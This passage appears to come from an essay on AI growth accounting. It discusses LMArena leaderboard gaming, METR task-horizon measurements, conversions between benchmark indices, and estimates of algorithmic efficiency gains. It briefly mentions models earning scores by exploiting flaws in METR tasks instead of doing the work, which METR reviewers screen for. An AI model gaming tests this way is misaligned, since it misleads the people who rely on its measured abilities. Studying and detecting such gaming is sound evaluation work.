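The programmer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first reply had skipped over the unpublished scores, which encourage companies to game the leaderboard and, if published, would show outsiders how well those companies are doing. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still lets developers test several versions and see the results privately, but since September 2025 Arena has marked the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until the model collects enough votes after release. The new votes correct for noise in the private results, but developers can still choose the version that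 appeals most to voters.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google had received 19.2 percent of all contest data and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7 percent. LMArena replied that open models made up 40.9 percent. Most of this difference comes from definitions, because Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9 percent, and including them brings the total for open models to 38.6 percent.

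Access to this data could matter a great deal. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. That is a gain of about 200 Elo points, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show what human voters would do. ArenaHard scores had correlated closely with Arena ratings, but that correlation can break down once developers train for the test.

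Singh and colleagues also reported that LMArena had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. LMArena now publishes a list of retired models.

### Preference and work

An Elo-based residual measures growth in the odds that voters prefer a model to its rivals, beyond the growth that compute or other inputs explain. Those odds are a sensible output measure for a chatbot company whose users can switch to rivals, but a poor one for estimating how much more research or programming AI can do.

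The table compares the Arena ratings of Anthropic's recent models from November with their scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and shows how far the two measures can diverge.

| Model | Arena rating | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,503 | 156 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,501 | 156 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,504 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,502 | 174 |

The index values come from different dates, and some models ran with different reasoning settings on the two measures, but neither difference is likely to explain an 18-point gain. On Arena, Anthropic made no progress between the first model and the last, so any growth in its inputs would make the residual negative. On the index, its progress over the same models equaled more than a year of gains at the recent pace. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which led the index in September, was not among Arena's top fifteen in November.

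This may be partly because Arena's main ranking covers everyday chat, where older models already answer well. However, IT之家 reported that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 were also within a point of one another on Arena's coding ranking in September. Voters judge an answer by reading it or trying it briefly, and may miss an error that would matter later.

Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data and so has a conflict of interest, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52 percent of them. In one case, voters had preferred an answer containing a made-up line from *The Wizard of Oz*. Voting at random would have produced about the same rate of disagreement, though Surge AI's reviewers may also have made mistakes.

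Arena has commercial reasons to address these weaknesses. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June. That month Arena also launched a ranking of models on longer tasks that uses signs of success or failure, such as whether users download the files a model produces or ask it to try again. These signals are closer to useful work than a vote between two answers, but Arena has already changed how it calculates two of them.

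## Task-horizon length

Arena's voters judge an answer in a minute or two, but much of the work people want from AI would take a person hours. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon is on a ratio scale, since zero minutes is a true zero and four hours is twice two hours, so its growth rate has a clear meaning. However, each doubling may not be an equal step in capability.

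### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, at three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies 30-fold by writing code for graphics chips. A computer scores every task.

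The first step is to time people on the tasks. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts by skilled professionals, totaling 2,529 hours. Only 286 of the 558 attempts on the longer tasks succeeded. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.

Next, METR runs each model on the same tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the model attempts each task six times, working inside a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model earned its score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing the work.

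The last step is to fit a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon, σ is the same logistic curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 on the original tasks. With that slope, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 65 percent of half-hour tasks and 35 percent of two-hour tasks.

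The method resembles item response theory, except that it measures each task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it, so METR can place a new task on its scale without running any model.

In a note on common misreadings, METR (2026) defines a model's horizon as the amount of serial human labour that the model can replace with a 50 percent success rate. It adds that models usually finish much faster than people do, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works alone for four hours. Only serial labour counts, so solving a thousand separate one-hour problems is still a one-hour task, because a thousand people could do it in an hour.

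### The trend and its upper limit

Kwa and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model of early 2025, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and found that the frontier's horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The horizon therefore grew by a factor of 3.3 a year, which is a logarithmic growth rate of 1.2.

In January 2026, METR (2026) revised the task suite, raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The long-run doubling time was 196 days. By February, METR (2026) described the revised suite as nearly saturated, and in May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

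METR replaced the suite in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents results on a set that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the frontier's horizon doubles every 3.6 months. That is a continuous growth rate of 2.3 a year, or a tenfold increase each year, but the change of tasks makes it hard to tell how much of the difference from the older trend is real.

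The residual depends heavily on how fast the task horizon doubles. If compute contributes 0.6 a year, the residual is 0.6 with a seven-month doubling time and 1.7 with a 3.6-month doubling time.

### Minutes, doublings and points of score

Measuring capability in minutes of task horizon can give strange results. METR estimated a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. If capability is proportional to minutes, this one version update, a gain of 426 minutes, brought more progress than the whole earlier history of AI. In doublings, the gain was 1.3. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is imprecise, but the same thing happens in any series that keeps doubling, because the latest doubling adds more than all the earlier doublings combined.

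The logarithm of a model's task horizon is nearly linear in its raw score, the share of the same tasks it solves. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a gain of about 6 percentage points in that score. The same models can therefore show a steep rise in horizon length, measured in minutes, and a steady rise in raw score.

Arithmetic accounts for most of this straight line. Tasks in the older suites ran from about one second to 30 hours, or 16.7 doublings. If they are spread evenly over that span, each doubling contains 6 percent of the tasks, and a model that doubles its horizon solves about another 6 percent of the tasks. The line therefore reflects how METR chose its tasks, and it can't show that capability is proportional to the score. If METR added more tasks lasting one to ten hours, the score would climb faster over that range, while the horizon should stay about the same.

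Task horizons may grow exponentially because they are measured in human working time. Suppose each extra step in a task's difficulty doubles the time a person needs, and each extra step in a person's ability halves it. A model that improves by one step a year would then double its horizon every year, even though its ability rose at a constant pace. Research on human test takers gives this some support, because completion times tend to follow a lognormal distribution and differences in ability roughly multiply those times.

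How long a "two-hour task" takes depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some of METR's own programming jobs, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. Much of that gap comes from familiarity with the code, and few people would call the staff 5 to 18 times as capable. Timing slower people on every task would multiply all task lengths and horizons by about the same factor, so it would not change the growth rate of the horizon.

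Using the task horizon in minutes as the output measure can be defended, since employers pay for labour by the hour and a model that can do jobs twice as long may be worth twice as much. That depends on how much work comes in jobs of that length. If each doubling of task length covered the same amount of work, each doubling of the horizon would add the same amount of work the model could do, and the model's value would grow with the logarithm of the horizon.

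This disagreement doesn't affect the share of growth attributed to compute. An accountant who thinks capability is proportional to hours measures its growth as the yearly change in ln h. One who thinks it is proportional to the number of doublings should treat log₂ h as an index in points, like the Epoch index, and use its yearly change directly. Compute's share is the same either way because the two growth figures differ only by a constant factor.

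As with index points and Elo ratings, a percentage change in the number of doublings (log₂ h) is meaningless, because it depends on the unit of h. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, log₂ h rises by 16 percent if h is in minutes and by 57 percent if it is in hours.

There is evidence that doublings of the time horizon are not all the same size, although both accountants assume they are. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, while elsewhere the relationship was close to linear. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

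Suppose a developer makes the first of those gains in one year and the second in the next, with the same growth in compute each year. Measured output grows by 2.3 each year and the residual stays constant. If difficulty rises only a fifth as fast in the flat stretch as above it, true progress is five times as large in the second year as in the first. An account based on the horizon would not show any of this improvement in the developer's methods.

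### From index points to hours

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the formula behind the close fit between the Epoch index and time horizons:

h = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

with h in minutes and C on the paper's original scale. One unit of C multiplies the horizon by 40, so a doubling takes 0.19 units, or about 4.5 points on the published index. The frontier's pace of 0.55 units a year becomes a growth rate of 2.0, which is a doubling about every four months.

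For GPT-5, which scored 2.65, the formula gives 181 minutes, while METR measured 137. The estimate is about a third too high, which is only seven weeks of progress at the frontier's pace. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 on the published index converts to about 36 hours, close to the working week in METR's November results. This match is encouraging because the formula predates the model and most of the tasks now used to measure it, though one match could be luck.

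Converting the index to task-horizon length gives it a unit that is meaningful outside the benchmarks. The paper estimates the residual at about 0.3 index units a year, which converts to 1.1 a year in the natural logarithm of the horizon, equivalent to task length tripling each year.

Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 would convert to about 124 hours, or three working weeks. The paper fitted its straight line to models with horizons of a few hours at most, so this figure assumes that the line continues far beyond them. Any bend like the one Fithian found would also distort the figure.

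### Half-lives and reliability

A model that succeeds half the time is of little use for many jobs, so METR also reports an 80 percent horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was roughly five times shorter than the 50 percent horizon and followed a similar trend. The factor of five follows from the slope of the fitted curve. At a slope of 0.6, raising the success rate from 50 to 80 percent requires halving the task length 2.3 times, which makes the task about five times shorter.

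Ord proposed a simpler curve in 2025. Suppose a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of human working time that a task requires. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive material:

P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

The horizon h is the half-life. A model with a one-hour half-life succeeds on 50 percent of one-hour tasks, 25 percent of two-hour tasks and about 6 percent of four-hour tasks. This pattern is consistent with a long task being a chain of steps in which any one failure spoils the result, much like the chain of tokens in Schaeffer and colleagues' 2023 argument about sudden gains.

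The table compares the two curves for a model with a 50 percent horizon of one hour.

| Success rate | Logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 80 percent | 12 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 90 percent | 5 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99 percent | 18 seconds | 52 seconds |

If the failure rate is constant, the ratio between any two horizons is fixed. The 80 percent horizon is about a third of the 50 percent horizon, so both grow at the same rate and the accountant can use either. METR's logistic curve gives each model its own slope, so the growth rates can differ. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the logarithm of the 50 percent horizon rose by 0.90, while that of the 80 percent horizon rose by only 0.34 (about 40 percent growth). If compute contributed 0.2 over those months, the residual is 0.70 using the 50 percent horizon and 0.14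 using the 80 percent horizon.

Ord's curve treats all tasks of the same length alike, which the data don't support. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The failure rate could still be constant within each task. But if it varies from task to task, the average success rate falls quickly at first and then more slowly as tasks get longer, and the gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons widens beyond the factor of three.

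The same variation makes "80 percent" ambiguous. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical critique, distinguishes two horizons. The typical horizon is the task length at which a model has an 80 percent chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length, and the marginal horizon is the length at which it has an 80 percent chance on a task picked at random. Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance on the average task of some length, but half of the tasks are 3 logits easier than that and half are 3 logits harder. It then has a 99 percent chance on the easier tasks and a 17 percent chance on the harder ones, so its success rate on a random task of that length is only 58 percent.

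For the most capable model in that analysis, the typical 80 percent horizon was about 110 minutes and the marginal one about 5 minutes, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. METR fits its curve to every attempt on every task, including the unusually hard ones, which brings its figure closer to the marginal definition, although the critique describes it as roughly a typical horizon. A growth account can use either definition if it applies the same one to every model.

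METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would take something like 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, with very few faulty ones. If errors made 2 percent of the tasks impossible, every model would have a 99 percent horizon of zero.

### Few long tasks and an assumed curve

The estimates are least certain for the best models. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most for frontier models in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60 percent of tasks between one and two hours but on none between two and four, and the logistic curve gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. A company that trained its models on the subjects of those 14 tasks could have raised their measured horizon considerably.

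By early 2026 the problem had moved to longer tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the task horizon of Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that human times for the longest tasks are more often guessed than measured. If the estimate for Opus 4.5 were exact, growth between the two models could be anything from 0.08 to 2.6. The true range is probably narrower, because both models attempted the same tasks and their estimates share some errors, but it is still far too wide to calculate a residual for a single release.

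The choice of curve adds to the uncertainty. METR (2026) reports that reasonable alternatives to its logistic fit can lower the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent and raise their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. The logistic fit is sensitive to failures on very easy tasks, which flatten its slope.

Doing better on short tasks can lower a model's measured horizon. If one edits the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds on all the short tasks it failed, its 50 percent horizon falls by about 25 percent, because the curve becomes steeper and crosses the 50 percent line earlier. A developer who fixed careless mistakes on short tasks and changed nothing else would therefore see the log of measured output fall by 0.29, and the whole fall would go into the residual.

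Errors in the human times do less harm, because many of them affect all models alike. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in those times. An error as large as the typical difference between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR leaves out people who tried and failed when it averages the times, and counting them raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.

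METR may have assigned its best people to its hardest tasks, a possible bias that remains untested. If it did, those tasks took less time than they would have taken the people who did the easy ones. For example, if the people on eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those on one-minute tasks, a model whose time horizon rose from one minute to eight hours would seem to gain 8.9 doublings, when using the same people throughout would have given 9.9. The account would then understate output growth by about a tenth, and the residual by a larger percentage.

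### Clean tasks and real work

Unlike most jobs, METR's older tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large fraction of knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading. It says an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire or freelancer could do in eight hours than to a day's work by someone who knows the project, and that horizons across all economically valuable tasks probably span several orders of magnitude.

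For growth accounting, a gap between test tasks and real work matters only if it changes over time. If models can do two-hour test tasks but only ten-minute real ones, that factor of twelve doesn't affect the growth rate as long as it stays constant. Kwa and colleagues looked for a changing gap by scoring their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether conditions change during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both.

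METR also estimated horizons in other fields and found similar exponential trends at different levels. The measure makes little sense where human time is a weak predictor of what AI finds hard, so METR excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if, for more than half of the models, doubling task length raised the odds of failure by less than 28 percent. Where only an overall benchmark score was available, METR had to assume the average slope of 0.6, so those horizons are just rescaled logits of accuracy.

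Newer evidence points to a larger gap for work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the open-ended tests in METR's November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so models may be improving faster on checkable tasks, which make up most of the horizon measure, than on other work.

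Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between horizons extrapolated from benchmarks and those for AI companies' internal work is wide and growing. Naam converted scores on the Epoch index into 80 percent horizons and compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google have published for their own internal work. The conversion gave 26.7 hours for the frontier on September 1, 2026, which was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. Between June and October, OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the horizon extrapolated from the index.

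Part of the ratio comes from the extrapolation. METR's November figure for GPT-6 Astra, about 40 hours at 50 percent success, implies about eight hours at 80 percent if the old factor of five still holds. That is still 40 times OpenAI's estimate. Impossible tasks could explain some of the remaining gap, an objection Naam discusses. People had completed every task in METR's original suite at least once, but nobody can guarantee that for requests made during ordinary work. If a fifth of those requests were impossible, no model could reach an 80 percent horizon of any length.

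The slower growth matters more for growth accounting, because a constant factor can't explain it. If METR's horizons double every 3.6 months and internal horizons double half as often, output growth falls from 2.3 to 1.2 a year. If compute contributes the same amount, a residual of 1.7 falls to 0.6. A few months of data from one company are too little to establish the size of the drop, but they suggest that a residual based on METR's tasks describes progress on well-specified technical work and may be too high for other work.

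### Horizon growth and compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used the horizon as an output measure in 2025 to ask what would happen if compute grew more slowly. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute and on algorithms:

growth of h = ε × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

Algorithms improve through experiments, which also use compute, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. Steady algorithmic progress therefore requires steadily growing compute, and its pace is proportional to compute's growth rate. Since the horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, the three conclude that the horizon's growth is proportional to compute's.

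If compute grows sixfold a year, or 1.8 in logarithms, and the horizon grows by 1.2 in logarithms, the horizon grows 0.66 units for each unit of compute growth. If logarithmic compute growth fell by half, to a factor of about 2.4 a year, and this ratio held, the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven. Using OpenAI's projections of its own compute, Whitfill and colleagues estimated that AI would reach a one-month horizon at 80 percent reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests.

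Their model also changes what the residual means. Suppose the direct effect of training compute explains 0.6 of the 1.2, and better algorithms explain the other 0.6. Ordinary growth accounting would treat the second 0.6 as a residual, and readers might infer that this part would continue if training runs stopped growing. In this model it would shrink along with compute, because the experiments that produce better algorithms need compute.

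The argument depends on two nearly straight trends, which are weak evidence that one caused the other. Research staff grew over the same years and could account for some of the algorithmic progress. The model also rules out AI systems speeding up algorithmic research without growth in compute. METR's November figures fit the model somewhat poorly. If the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months instead of every seven, strict proportionality would require compute growth to have risen from sixfold to more than thirtyfold a year.

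## Compute-equivalent units

In Whitfill and colleagues' model of the time horizon, the same elasticity multiplies both training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Dividing the residual by that elasticity converts it from a growth rate of capability to a growth rate of compute. It then measures how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement without better methods. Rescaling the capability index doesn't change this residual, but it depends heavily on how steeply capability rises with compute, which researchers know only roughly.

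### Why the scale drops out

In this section, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and Q is the output index. Suppose that Q depends only on the product of A and C:

Q = h(A · C)

Here h can be any smooth, increasing function. The product A · C is effective compute. Epoch AI gives the example of a developer who finds a better method and can now train a model that would have needed a larger budget under the old one. Fogelson and colleagues use the term more broadly. They start from a developer's spending and also multiply by hardware efficiency, the number of operations a dollar buys. An account that measures compute in FLOP should leave out hardware efficiency, because the FLOP count already includes the extra compute that cheaper chips make possible.

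If ε is the elasticity of Q with respect to compute, then

growth of Q = ε × (growth of A + growth of C)

Subtracting compute's contribution leaves the ordinary residual, ε × growth of A. This depends on the scale because ε does. Dividing by ε removes the dependence:

growth of A = (growth of Q) / ε − growth of C

Dividing the growth of Q by its elasticity ε with respect to compute gives the same result if Q is replaced by any smooth, increasing function φ(Q). Near a given score, a 1 percent rise in Q becomes an m percent rise in φ(Q), where m = Qφ′(Q)/φ(Q). The replacement therefore multiplies both growth and elasticity by m, which cancels in the ratio. The same argument works for an index in points, because the size of a point cancels when the yearly gain in points is divided by the points gained per log unit of compute.

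The six-model benchmark example shows the effect. Each year, the logit of accuracy rose by 1 and compute grew sixfold (1.79 in natural logs). The elasticity of the odds was 0.279. The table uses the average elasticity over each year instead of a fixed one.

| Output index | Year | Growth | Elasticity | Ordinary residual | Growth of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | First | 0.813 | 0.227 | 0.41 | 1.79 |
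| Accuracy | Last | 0.078 | 0.022 | 0.04 | 1.79 |
| Tasks per error | First | 0.186 | 0.052 | 0.09 | 1.79 |
| Tasks per error | Last | 0.922 | 0.257 | 0.46 | 1.79 |
| Odds | Every year | 1.000 | 0.279 | 0.50 | 1.79 |

The ordinary residual ranges from 0.04 to 0.50 across the rows, but efficiency grows sixfold a year in all of them. The accountant no longer has to decide which index has a constant elasticity, but someone has to measure the elasticity at each score, usually by training small and large models with the same method.

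Compute-equivalent units compare the compute that different methods need to reach the same performance. If an old method needs 600 units of compute to match what a new one achieves with 100, the new method is six times as efficient. This calculation requires the index only to order models, because equal scores stay equal under any relabelling. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the compute-equivalent gain of a new method over an old one as the number f for which the new method, with compute C/f, performs as well as the old one with compute C.

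The accountant has to measure the elasticity on the same scale as the growth of Q, and at the same score. For example, dividing the final year's growth in accuracy by the first year's elasticity would give 0.34. After subtracting 1.79 for compute, the accountant would conclude that efficiency had fallen by about three-quarters.

The other condition is that better methods have the same effect as multiplying compute by a factor that is the same for small and large training runs. Otherwise, the answer varies with the size of the training run, so no single number A describes a developer's methods. Relabelling the index still makes no difference, because m cancels as before.

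### An estimate of sixfold a year

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies this method to the capability scale behind the Epoch index. Capability again equals a slope k times the logarithm of training compute, plus a term b for the quality of a model's algorithms and data.

The first step is to estimate k from families of models that share a training recipe but differ in compute. The three families with enough data were Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. Their average slope was 0.168 capability units per log unit of compute. The next step is to calculate b for every model with a compute estimate and track it over time. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 units a year. The paper left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, because their own training compute understates the compute needed to make them.

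Efficiency therefore grows by 0.297/0.168 = 1.77 natural-log units per year, or a factor of about 6. The table shows the same calculation on other scales.

| Scale | Yearly gain at fixed compute | Gain per log unit of compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper's capability scale | 0.297 | 0.168 | 1.77 |
| Published Epoch index, in points | 7.07 | 4.00 | 1.77 |
| Logarithm of the time horizon | 1.10 | 0.62 | 1.77 |
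| Percentage points on WinoGrande, near a score of 90 percent | 2.67 | 1.51 | 1.77 |

The third row multiplies both numbers by 3.69, the factor that converts capability units into the logarithm of the time horizon. The last row uses the paper's logistic curve, so its entries would be larger at a score of 50 percent, but their ratio would be the same.

The estimate also fits the known growth in compute. The frontier gained about 0.55 units a year in total, which leaves 0.25 for compute. At a slope of 0.168, the natural log of compute grew by 1.5 a year, a 4.5-fold annual increase. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

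The estimate's main weakness is its sensitivity to the slope. With the LLaMA 2 slope of 0.20, the paper's estimate is about fourfold a year, with a 95 percent interval of 1 to 10. With the LLaMA 3.1 slope of 0.12, it is about 20-fold, with an interval of 7 to 50. The two intervals together span 1 to 50, where 1 means no progress.

A modest change in slope matters this much because the gain is divided by the slope. The frontier's gain of 0.55 units implies that the natural log of effective compute grew by 2.75 if the slope is 0.20, and by 4.58 if it is 0.12. Subtracting 1.5 for compute leaves 1.25 or 3.08, which correspond to factors of 3.5 and 22. The researchers were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 slope but had no strong reason to exclude it.

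Using more models doesn't solve the problem. A line through all the models with compute estimates has a slope of 0.22, which lowers the estimate to 2.7-fold a year. But as in Merali's regression, this slope includes some of the gains from better methods. The paper also reports a regression on compute and release date together, which gave 20-fold, but compute and time rise together so closely that their effects can hardly be separated in the data.

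Cunningham and colleagues also run a regression across models, which gives about 6.5 points on the published index per log unit of compute, compared with 4.0 from the LLaMA families. Suppose the frontier gains 14 points a year, its recent pace, while compute grows sixfold. A slope of 4.0 then implies that efficiency grows 5.5-fold a year, and a slope of 6.5 implies 1.4-fold. Compute growth is also uncertain. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If compute hadn't grown at all, a slope of 4.0 would imply a 33-fold yearly gain in efficiency.

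We can avoid using the slope by looking for later models that reached the same capability with less compute. The *Rosetta Stone* paper did this for ten narrow bands of capability and found yearly reductions between twofold and 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. Each band contained only 6 to 12 models, and single comparisons can be very misleading. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute, which would compound to a 244-million-fold improvement in a year if it continued every month.

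### Other estimates of algorithmic progress

The earliest widely cited estimate came from image recognition. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues developed the framework of compute-equivalent gains and applied it to improvements made after the main training run.

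*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) became the standard reference for language models. Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to hundreds of published results and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every eight months, a gain of 2.8-fold a year and 22,000-fold over roughly a decade.

Their statistical model assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill argued in 2025 that this assumption could bias the result considerably. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, called the objection potentially devastating and accepted that true growth might be up to nine times slower.

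Several later estimates came out close to the original. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares the eight-month halving time with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year and an estimate of threefold a year from the prices of open models. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one figure is a guess and another is based on the cost of using models rather than training them. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of 3.5-fold a year for all the methods that go into a model.

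More recent figures are higher. Epoch AI's survey of pretraining estimates found central values and error bars ranging from 1.1- to 300-fold a year. Ho's own best guess for all training, including the stages after pretraining, was tenfold, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach each level on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. A subjectively weighted average of the trends gives about 60-fold a year, so the compute required halves about every two months.

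The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The MIRI estimate describes how quickly later developers can cheaply repeat an existing result, when they know it is possible and can often train on the leader's outputs. The frontier estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes models that reached new levels. A catch-up rate like MIRI's is therefore unsuitable for explaining progress at the frontier.

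Training on another model's outputs also hides an input, the compute used to train that other model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of the abilities of a larger one, BERT, using 3 percent of the compute. That looks like a 33-fold gain in efficiency, but DistilBERT couldn't have existed without BERT. If the account leaves out BERT's compute, the residual is too high.

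High estimates of progress, such as tenfold a year, imply that DeepSeek-V3's methods are about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho found this hard to believe, since the two models' architectures aren't that different, and suggested that much of the gain came from better data. Developers now filter their training text heavily, write synthetic examples for the skills they want, and spend billions of dollars on data. Growth accounting should attribute part of that gain to data as an input.

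A direct comparison gives a more moderate figure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU than GPT-3 did, with about the same training compute. Epoch AI used the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among GPT models that don't reason before answering to calculate a yearly efficiency gain of two- to fivefold.

The choice of efficiency estimate also affects how productive AI research appears. Because efficiency has a ratio scale, it can be the output of a second account whose input is research effort. Cunningham and colleagues define growth in research effort as a spending-weighted average of growth in researchers, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI systems used in research. If progress is steady, the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort gives the long-run return to research. They assume both grow threefold a year, so the return is 1. If efficiency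 grew tenfold a year instead, the return would be 2.1.

### Gains that grow with the training run

All these estimates describe efficiency with one number. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether one number is enough by training several kinds of language model, ranging from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They compared modern Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, with LSTMs, the leading design before 2017.

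The curves were fitted to the loss that remained after subtracting an irreducible 1.9 nats. This reducible loss fell as compute to the power of −0.093 for Transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. Because the Transformer's curve is steeper, its advantage grows with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 nats. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute roughly doubled this ratio.

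Most of the other improvements had about the same effect at every size. The researchers also trained a "retro" Transformer without several later refinements, and its loss fell almost as steeply as the modern one's. Multiplying the individual gains from LSTM to modern Transformer gives a 21.7-fold improvement, but the actual combined improvement was 7.9-fold. A growth accountant therefore can't estimate A by multiplying published gains from separate techniques.

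Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, at about 10²² FLOP. They estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. Replacing LSTMs with early Transformers accounted for a factor of 352. Another factor of 3.7 came from dividing compute better between model size and data, as Chinchilla did, a gain that also changes with scale. Together, the two changes account for 88 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. For training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over the same period may have been only about 20-fold.

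Such gains are hard to attribute in a growth account because they come partly from the method and partly from the compute. Suppose a developer keeps using the same Transformer design and raises compute sixfold a year. With the Transformer's own elasticity of 0.093, compute explains all the progress and efficiency doesn't grow. With the LSTM's elasticity of 0.067, the formula gives (0.093/0.067 − 1) × 1.79 = 0.70, so efficiency appears to double every year even though the design hasn't changed.

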